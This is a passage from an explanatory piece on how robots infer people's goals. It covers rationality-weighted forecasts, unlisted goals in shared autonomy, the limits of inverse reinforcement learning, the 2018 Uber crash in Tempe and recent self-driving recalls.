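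The robot's planner uses the forecast to check each point on a possible route. It adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision at that moment, allowing for how far the robot may stray from its planned path. It rejects the point if the total exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. In the kitchen, after two steps south, the chance that she will be two tiles further south in two steps' time is 0.4% with β fixed and 4.6% with β inferred, so only the observer that infers β would keep a robot off that tile.

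The threshold applies to each moment separately, not to the whole route, so ten moments at 1% each could add up to a risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, and rely on the robot replanning as its forecasts change.

### The quadcopter tests

To test the method, the researchers recorded 16 people walking in three settings, 48 walks in all, and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared inferred β with fixed values of 0.05, which means very little trust in the model, and 10, which means a great deal.

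When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the version that inferred β kept further from them than the other two did and reached its own goal sooner. In the third setting, people walked to two goals that the robot knew and then to one that it didn't. Inferring β saved the robot several seconds in this setting, but it came about as close to people as it did with a fixed β.

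The method therefore made the robot safer around an unseen obstacle but not around an unlisted goal. One possible reason is that random steps tend to cancel out, whereas someone walking to an unlisted goal keeps heading towards it. The woman may be about to take four steps south, but even if the observer puts all its probability on β being 0, it gives that path only a 0.4% chance, which is below the 1% threshold. The robot would correct its forecast as she approached, but it would then have less time to move. The replayed walkers also couldn't react to the quadcopter, so the tests don't show how the two would affect each other.

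*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) extends this work. In one demonstration with real people, fixing β at 20 led to a collision. Bajcsy also calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a person doesn't fit its model. In a simulated bookshop, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds depending on where the person started, and it also varied with the robot's prior. A person walks one to three metres in that time. Another of Bajcsy's methods uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions, then plans for everywhere the remaining actions could take the person, instead of averaging over random steps.

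A richer model can also give the observer less reason for doubt. In *Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction*, Taherahmadi (2022) infers the goal, β and how far ahead the person plans, and takes the person's walking speed into account. If three possible goals lie in a line, someone walking fast is more likely to be heading for the furthest one, but the earlier model assumed a constant walking speed and couldn't use this clue.

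### Low confidence has many causes

A low β shows that the robot's model fits badly, but the robot can't tell why from β alone. The woman may want something that isn't on the robot's list of goals, be avoiding something the robot hasn't seen, be mistaken about where the kettle is, or just be dithering. A tracking error would look the same. Each of these causes calls for a different response.

The warning can also fail to appear. Before the woman turned south, her path to the towel was also a perfect path to the kettle, so the observer's confidence in its model rose while its answer was wrong. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem with a robot arm that was learning how to carry a cup of coffee. They asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a preference that the robot's model did not include. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and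 from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop corrected this, so varied evidence helps. Deliberate deception is a harder case, because an efficient walk to a decoy looks perfectly rational.

Bobu and colleagues also found the opposite error. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table, an objective the robot did know about. The mathematically best path drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. The robot couldn't clearly identify the objective from one demonstration and needed all 12.

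### Finding the missing goal

An unlisted goal does the most damage when the robot helps control the movement. *SARI* (2022) opens with the example of a disabled user steering a robot arm towards the fridge. If opening the fridge is not among the arm's known tasks, a standard system treats the movement as a mistake and pulls the arm towards one of those tasks instead.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) estimates a separate β for each known task to prevent this. Each estimate is inversely proportional to the cost the movement has wasted per step if that task is the true one. After two steps east and two south, the woman has wasted 1 unit per step if she wants the kettle, 2 if she wants the door and none if she wants the towel. When every known task has a low β, the robot gives the user full control, asks for demonstrations,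 and learns a cost function for the new task from them.

In a test with a simulated arm moving to an unlisted goal, the probability of one wrong goal quickly rose to 1, while the estimated β stayed low for every goal. Eleven people then tried the system. On two tasks new to the robot, they made smaller errors with less effort than with a standard method that assumed β = 1. After five demonstrations of each task, the robot could help with both. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic user doing a familiar task might look like someone starting a new one. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) uses a trained network instead of β to decide when the robot's confidence is too low for it to help.

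A system that learns from demonstrations can identify the goal only after the person has done the task without help. Newer systems try to propose the goal sooner. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the robot's hand to find objects the user might be reaching for. This method did as well as a system that was given the possible goals in advance, but it can propose only goals in the camera's view.

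Language models can suggest less visible goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that helps someone cook without relying on a fixed list of possible dishes. After each action, a language model scores the candidate goals, drops those that no longer fit and adds new ones. BALI made fewer mistakes than systems that used only speech or only actions.

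Most research still assumes a closed list of goals, and *GRAIL* (2026) acknowledges that its own method does too. Even the "dynamic" version of the problem in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) gives the observer each new set of goals. WoRD can accept new goals without retraining but can't discover them.

BALI still depends on its language model to suggest the right goal in time. It asks the person a question when its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is a large enough fraction of the maximum for the number of goals it is considering. With only the kettle and the door on its list of goals and β fixed at 1, that fraction is about 6% after the woman turns south, so the robot would probably not ask her anything unless the towel was already on the list.

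## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

Suppose the robot has watched the woman in the kitchen for years. It knows how likely she is to take each action in every situation, and its list of possible goals is complete. It can predict her as well as anyone could, but it may still not know what she wants.

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced IRL. They worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. As in the taxi example, that set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, so an observer needs a further rule to choose among them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a rule Ng and Russell used that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. A rule like this selects one reward function, but the behaviour is no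 better evidence for that function than for the others in the set.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The softmax rule excludes the zero reward, since someone with no preferences would act at random. But several other reward functions can still fit the same behaviour. Suppose the woman can heat water in the kettle or in a pan, and then makes coffee. The table gives two possible reward functions.

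| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Heat cold water in the kettle | −1 | 3 |
| Heat cold water in a pan | −2 | 2 |
| Make and drink the coffee | 4 | 0 |

Under Reward A, she values the coffee and finds heating the water a chore. Under Reward B, she enjoys heating the water and doesn't care about the coffee. Under both rewards, the kettle route is worth 3 in total and the pan route is worth 2. At every choice she faces, the gap in value between her options is the same under both rewards, so she behaves the same way whichever reward she has.

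Reward B is Reward A with 4 units moved from the coffee to the step before it. The general form of such a change is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here h can be any function of the state. In the example it is 4 when the water is hot and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and it is 1 in the example. The change adds an amount when she enters a state and subtracts the same amount when she leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour cannot determine h, however rich the data.

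Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability. If the woman uses the kettle 73% of the time and the pan 27%, the rewards are −0.31 and −1.31. A softmax model with these rewards reproduces her behaviour exactly, but the rewards contain no information beyond how often she does each thing.

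### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the observer has known how the woman turns her desires into actions. In reality it has to infer that as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process a *planner* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching.

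They then prove that any reward function fits any policy when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The table shows three pairs of planner and reward function that fit the behaviour of a woman who makes coffee every morning.

| Planner | Reward | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does what serves her reward best | Coffee is good | Putting the kettle on |
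| Anti-rational: does what serves it worst | Coffee is bad | Hiding the coffee |
| Fixed habit: does the same whatever the reward | Nothing matters | Nothing |

No recording of her behaviour could show which of these pairs is correct. The rational and anti-rational pairs also predict the same behaviour in any other kitchen, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her actions unchanged.

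A robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. A policy's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so that one could be the woman's.

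### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every pair that fits contains the whole policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
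2. The absurd pairs add almost nothing to the policy. The habit pair is the policy plus a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
3. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair needs extra information, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those buyers would have to include the size of this effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

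A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd and reversed pairs are simple, given a programming language in which operations like "take the largest" or "reverse the sign" are short. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, mainly because people disagree about what counts as rational and have long failed to find a simple theory of rationality. Even without the conjecture, the reversed pair means that a robot guided only by simplicity would find "she loves coffee" and "she hates coffee" about equally likely. Considering the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

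### Mistaken beliefs and different desires

A more ordinary version of the problem arises when the observer doesn't know what a person believes. Suppose the woman opens the cupboard where the cups used to be. She may want a cup and not know that they have moved, or she may know that the cupboard is empty and want somewhere to put the shopping.

Suppose the prior probability that she wants a cup is 70%. If she thinks the cups are still in the cupboard, she opens it with probability 0.9 when she wants a cup. If she knows it is empty, she opens it with probability 0.5 when she wants space. If she thinks the cupboard is no use to her, she opens it with probability 0.02. The observer's inference about what she wants therefore depends heavily on what the observer assumes she knows.

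| Chance that she doesn't know the cups have moved | Probability that she wants a cup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.86 |

A record of what she has seen, like the one PIP-ToM keeps, can narrow the first column. Her next action also helps. If she goes straight on to another cupboard and takes out a cup, the shopping becomes an unlikely explanation.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, opposite desires could explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because she trusts the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because she trusts his confidence. Seeing how she reached the decision could show which she wanted, but only to an observer that knew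 what her brain signals represented.

There are also far more unknowns than observations. With 10 states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 independent probabilities. To explain them, the observer has to infer 30 rewards and 270 independent probabilities for what the person believes each action will lead to. Researchers usually make assumptions about either the rewards or the beliefs so they can infer the other. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct and then infer their preferences. A study of professional tennis players instead assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred what they believe about their chances when serving in each direction. The result also depended on restrictions on the form those beliefs could take.

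### How wrong can the model of choice be?

Almost all IRL methods rule out the absurd pairs by assuming that people are roughly rational. No formula for rough rationality is exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this tolerance for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. The table shows which errors still let the observer infer a reward that has the same best policies as the true reward, or that ranks all policies in the same order.

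| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely and no action has zero probability | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Perfect rationality | None | None |

The softmax model works with any pattern of mistakes, as long as the woman makes the best choice more often than any other. A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards, leaving their ranking unchanged. It mattered more in the earlier kitchen examples, where the costs were fixed and the observer was judging from a few steps.

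None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. Suppose the woman can have instant coffee now, worth 3 to her, or filter coffee two steps later, worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.6, the filter coffee is worth 1.8 at the moment of choice, so she usually takes the instant. An observer that knows the value of the instant but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that filter coffee is worth 2.2. A robot that used this estimate and could serve either coffee immediately would bring her the instant, even though she prefers the filter.

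In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest possible distance. They proved that an error in the discount factor, however small, removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. This happens because behaviour can't rule out a reward in which the function h is 1,000 in some state. With the right discount factor, the large terms from h cancel, but if the factor is off by 0.01, 10 units are left over, enough to outweigh every real preference in the coffee example. A slightly wrong account of what actions do, or a tiny change in the observed behaviour, has the same consequence.

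These theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the proof about small changes in behaviour uses people who are almost indifferent between their options, so their preferences differ very little from the opposite ones. They also cite the simulations in *Human irrationality*, where a more accurate model of the person could reduce the error in the inferred reward. Limiting the possible rewards can also help. If only one event has any value, such as picking up the mug, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. A short list of goals with fixed costs limits the rewards in this way, but it helps only if the person's real reward is one that the list allows.

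### What could supply the missing information?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

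The most obvious assumption to combine with observed behaviour is that people are usually good at getting what they want. This rules out the idea that someone who makes coffee every morning hates coffee. It helps less when people make systematic mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges that its method still returns a well-defined reward when the decision model is wrong, but that reward may not be the person's own. We also can't simply rely on people to judge whether they are rational. In an experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

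Watching a person in several environments can help show which reward they have. If the kettle breaks, a woman with Reward A switches to the pan. With Reward B, which rewards using the kettle whether or not the water gets hot, she keeps switching on the broken kettle. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. This is a strong answer to the ambiguity between A and B, but the proof assumes that the planner is known. It can't distinguish a rational coffee lover from an anti-rational coffee hater, because both would switch to the pan.

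New environments also raise the problem of beliefs again. On the first morning, the woman may try the kettle because she doesn't know it is broken. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring how a person falls short of optimal behaviour assumes that their policy never changes, which poorly describes someone getting used to a new kitchen.

Asking her a question, for example whether she would like somebody else to heat the water, can show whether Reward A or Reward B describes what she wants, even when years of watching her in the same kitchen cannot. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity left by different kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between possible courses of action, to help designers choose which kind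 to use.

A person's answer to a question is also behaviour. An anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what she wanted, so the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That seems a much safer assumption than any formula for how they walk around a kitchen. It isn't perfect, because people's answers about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The observer must also decide whether a question is worth interrupting the person.

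**Learning the biases from data.** An observer could also infer the planner from recordings instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof rules out inferring both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone. But if the observer knows the reward in some tasks, it can learn the person's biases there and apply them to other tasks. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β this way. The observer then has to assume that the person really wanted what the task required, and that her biases are the same in other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps met significant practical difficulties.

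### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless when predicting what the woman will do next in the same kitchen. Every explanation that reproduces her full policy makes the same forecast, so a robot arm that only has to avoid her hands can use any of them. But accurate forecasts are no evidence that the robot has correctly inferred what she wants, because an explanation in which she hates coffee can produce the same forecasts.

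Under the softmax and maximum entropy models, the inferred reward is also good enough for choosing actions in the environment where the observer learned it, even from a different starting point. Skalse and Abate proved that it ranks all policies correctly in that environment, provided the model of choice is right. This helps explain how IRL can be useful at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model that Google trained on 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The model can recommend good routes without identifying the travellers' exact reasons, because its recommendations cover much the same roads as the trips it was trained on.

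That guarantee no longer holds if actions start to have different effects, as the broken kettle shows. Economists face the same difficulty when they predict the effects of a new policy. Researchers estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what would happen if the tax were lower. Because the tax had rarely changed, they had little past behaviour to check the prediction against, so the prediction depends on the assumptions they used to choose one set of preferences. Rawat and Rust stress that some predictions about changed settings are the same whichever of the possible preferences is correct. For instance, if someone throws away the pan, the woman will use the kettle under either Reward A or Reward B.

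The robot can change the setting by helping her, even if it moves nothing in the kitchen. Suppose it heats the water before she comes in. Under Reward A, her morning is worth 4 instead of 3, because the robot has done a chore for her. Under Reward B, it is worth 0, because the robot has taken away the only part she enjoyed. Her past behaviour fits both rewards equally well, so the robot cannot infer from it whether she would want the water heated.

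## What happens when a machine acts on a wrong inference?

Researchers usually score goal inference by accuracy, the share of cases in which the goal the observer ranks highest is the true one. Accuracy weights every mistake equally, but once a robot acts on its inferences, some mistakes do much more harm than others. For example, a robot could injure a woman by reaching into her path, whereas heating water she would rather heat herself spoils a small pleasure.

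### Going or waiting

In the kitchen grid, the towel hangs at (3, −3), and the robot arm has to reach through the space in front of it. Waiting until the woman has gone past carries a penalty of 5 units. If the arm reaches without waiting and she wants the towel, they collide, and the penalty is 100. If she wants anything else, reaching carries no penalty. The expected penalty for reaching is therefore 100 times the probability that she wants the towel, so the arm should wait whenever that probability is above 5%.

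After she takes two steps east, the observer that lists all three goals gives the kettle a probability of 0.72 and the towel 0.27. Going has an expected cost of about 27, compared with 5 for waiting, so the arm should wait. Over 100 such mornings, waiting would be unnecessary on about 73 but would cost 500 in total, whereas always going would cost about 2,700. If the observer's list omits the towel, the expected cost of going appears to be zero, so the arm goes.

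Both observers rank the kettle first, so they get the same accuracy score. But the decision depends on the probability of a less likely goal, which accuracy doesn't measure.

A bad prior can also lead to a collision, but a designer can reduce the risk by setting a high penalty for collisions. With the priors from the other household, where people want the towel 1% of the time, the towel's probability after two steps is about 0.4%, and the arm moves. It would wait if the penalty were above about 1,200. If the towel is missing from the list, no penalty is high enough to make the arm wait.

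### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running experimental software from Uber's self-driving division. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* concentrates on the software.

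The software used lasers (lidar), radar and cameras to detect objects, and classed each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the class to decide what goal to assign to the object. A vehicle in a traffic lane would generally get the goal of driving along it. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross by extending their observed movement, but only while it kept classing them as pedestrians.

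The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. Whenever the object's class changed, the software stopped using those positions and started again. The table shows how this affected the predictions for the woman, who was crossing from the car's left to its right, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
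| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and on its path |

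The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Her positions and the lane widths imply she was walking across the road at a fairly steady 1.7 metres per second. Extending that movement in a straight line from 3.9 seconds before impact would have put her in the car's lane when the car arrived. But the software had only 0.3 seconds of history for her at that point, and only 0.1 seconds when it predicted that the "bicycle" would follow the left lane.

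At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right. The plan would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to pass, and the software detected an emergency.

### A second without braking

Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

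If the hazard remained, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the software recognised the emergency and at 39 mph when it hit the woman. Part of that slowing was for a right turn at the next junction.

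The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, just 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that even a very late prediction could have been useful if the car had responded differently.

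### The operator and the company

The response policy relied on an attentive operator. According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time.

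The investigators named the operator's distraction, rather than the software's predictions, as the probable cause of the crash. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber had reason to expect both failures. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. Research on automation also shows that people are poor at monitoring systems that rarely fail, and get worse as the systems become more reliable. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

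### How one error feeds another

The software made four kinds of error. Its perception system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The goals it could assign did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. It lost evidence by discarding her earlier positions, and its response policy delayed braking and then ruled out braking hard.

Adding the missing goal for pedestrians would have helped little while the software was classifying her as a vehicle. But if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement even without that goal.

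A perception error spreads into goal inference most easily when the software keeps only the most likely label. Suppose an object at the roadside has a 40% chance of being a vehicle, a 30% chance of being a pedestrian and a 30% chance of being a bicycle. Vehicles at that spot cross the road 1% of the time, pedestrians 50% and bicycles 10%. Averaging over the labels gives a crossing probability of 0.18, but keeping only the vehicle label gives 0.01. If the object then moves sideways in a way that is 18 times as likely if it is crossing as if it isn't, the first estimate rises to about 0.80 and the second to only about 0.15.

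| What the software keeps | Probability of crossing before the movement | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels and the movement | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| The top label and the movement | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| The top label only | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the car should slow down whenever the probability is above 5%, it can recover from a wrong label as long as it keeps the history of movement, but not if it loses that history too. Holtzen and colleagues' sampled plans avoid this problem because different particles can give the same object different labels.

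Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then, the software included crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a second employee rode in each car, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

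In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation included all the software changes at once, so it can't show which were necessary. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, where the car has more time to respond.

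### Recalls over wrong predictions

Three American operators of self-driving cars filed recalls in 2024 and 2025 that involved wrong predictions of another road user's movement. Each operator owned the recalled cars and fixed the problem with new software. Such predictions need not involve any inference about a driver's goal.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, describes the clearest case of misplaced confidence. At speeds above 40 mph, when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the Zoox vehicle's lane. The Zoox vehicle might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time. An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025, injuring no one. Zoox paused its driverless service, confirmed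 the cause within three days and updated the whole fleet within nine.

In Tempe, the software failed to predict that someone would enter the lane. Zoox's software predicted an entry that didn't happen, so always assuming that other road users will enter the lane doesn't solve the problem. If a car seems about to drive across, the path behind it looks clear, but that path becomes dangerous if the car stops.

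Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles whose software could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle being towed backwards and at an angle. In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup this way, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car hit it, and another did the same a few minutes later, both at low relative speeds. Nobody was hurt. Waymo called such scenes exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake whenever they meet one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls, said that wrongly predicting another vehicle's movement increases the risk of a crash.

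Braking unnecessarily can also cause crashes. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. Cruise gave three possible reasons: a wrong prediction of the follower's path, less precise sensing at close range, or a mistaken response to something ahead. It identified eight collisions that might be related. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the government's investigation, lists ten crashes that Cruise vehicles contributed to. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian.

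These figures don't show how many crashes resulted from wrong predictions, because neither document breaks them down by the three causes. The investigation also counted 7,632 hard-braking events, but this total includes every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but filed the recall to settle the investigation. Still, the injuries show that Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution left the car dependent on a distracted operator.

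### Help towards the wrong goal

A car that predicts the wrong movement can at least keep its distance. An assistive robot shares control with its user, so a wrong inference can move the user's own arm or tool away from what she wants. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built a system that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. It mixes two commands:

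movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share, α, depends on its confidence, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot doesn't help when the difference is 0.3 or less. Above 0.9, it takes its maximum share of 70%.

Suppose the kitchen grid is a tabletop, and the woman is steering the arm across it to the towel. She has moved it two squares east and one south. With the towel on the list, its probability is 0.64 and the kettle's is 0.36. The difference of 0.28 is small enough that the robot leaves her in control. If the towel is not on the list, the kettle's probability is 0.993, and the robot takes its full 70% share of control to steer towards the kettle, which is now one square east and one north of the arm. If she keeps pushing south, and the two commands are equally strong, the arm moves east and slightly north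 despite her push.

Jain and Argall compared several ways of inferring the goal, with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. One method used the arm's whole path but did not allow for a change of goal. When people switched to a different object partway through, it often gave a high probability to the wrong one. Jain and Argall's best method recovered better from such changes. It allowed a 10% chance of a change of goal at each update and used both the arm's distance from each object and the user's joystick commands.

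Their results also show why a robot's designer should count confident mistakes separately from correct answers. In tests on recorded arm movements, a simple rule based on distance was confidently right less often than any other method, but it was also confidently wrong least often, because it usually stayed undecided until the arm had almost arrived. Whether that makes it worse than the other methods depends on how much harm wrong help does compared with late help. Human observers of the same movements also tended to express uncertainty rather than guess wrongly.

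With help from Jain and Argall's best method, people finished tasks faster and switched between the joystick's control modes less often than without help. Jain and Argall argue that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help, but they didn't measure this, because they never used the method that made confident wrong inferences to steer the robot arm. Their volunteers also had no motor impairments. Someone who controls the arm by sipping and puffing on a tube may find it much harder to correct a mistake.

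A small study by Zurek and colleagues gives more direct evidence. On tasks that weren't on the robot's list, people did better when the robot could hand over control than when it kept helping.

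## How should a machine act while the person's goal is still uncertain?

Jain and Argall's robot arm gives no help until one goal is clearly more likely than the others. This avoids pulling the user towards the wrong object, but may leave her to do most of the work. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) proposed helping from the start, with movements that are useful for several goals at once. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot jointly control a device, here an arm that the person steers with joysticks.

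Acting on a single goal is still common. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* scores each object by how close it is and how well the user's command points towards it, then helps only with the highest-scoring object.

### Averaging over the goals

Javdani and colleagues model the robot's problem as a POMDP in which the user's goal is the only hidden part. The robot infers a probability for each goal from the user's commands, using the maximum entropy model. It then rates each possible movement by

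Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × Q(a, g)

b(g) is the current probability of goal g, and Q(a, g) is the value of movement a if the goal is g and the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. The robot chooses the movement with the highest average value, which is also the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the arm is on a tabletop grid and receives a penalty of 1 for each step, whether it moves or stays still. The kettle is three squares east, and the towel is three squares east and three south. The two are equally likely to be the goal.

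| Movement | Total cost if she wants the kettle | Total cost if she wants the towel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| South | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Stay | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| North or west | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

The robot moves east because that is on a shortest route to both objects. A robot that waited for one goal to become more likely would do nothing. If the objects were instead three squares away on opposite sides of the arm, moving towards either one or staying still would each cost 4 on average, so no movement would help with both. Because the method also penalises departures from the user's command, the robot would in this case follow her commands until one goal became more likely.

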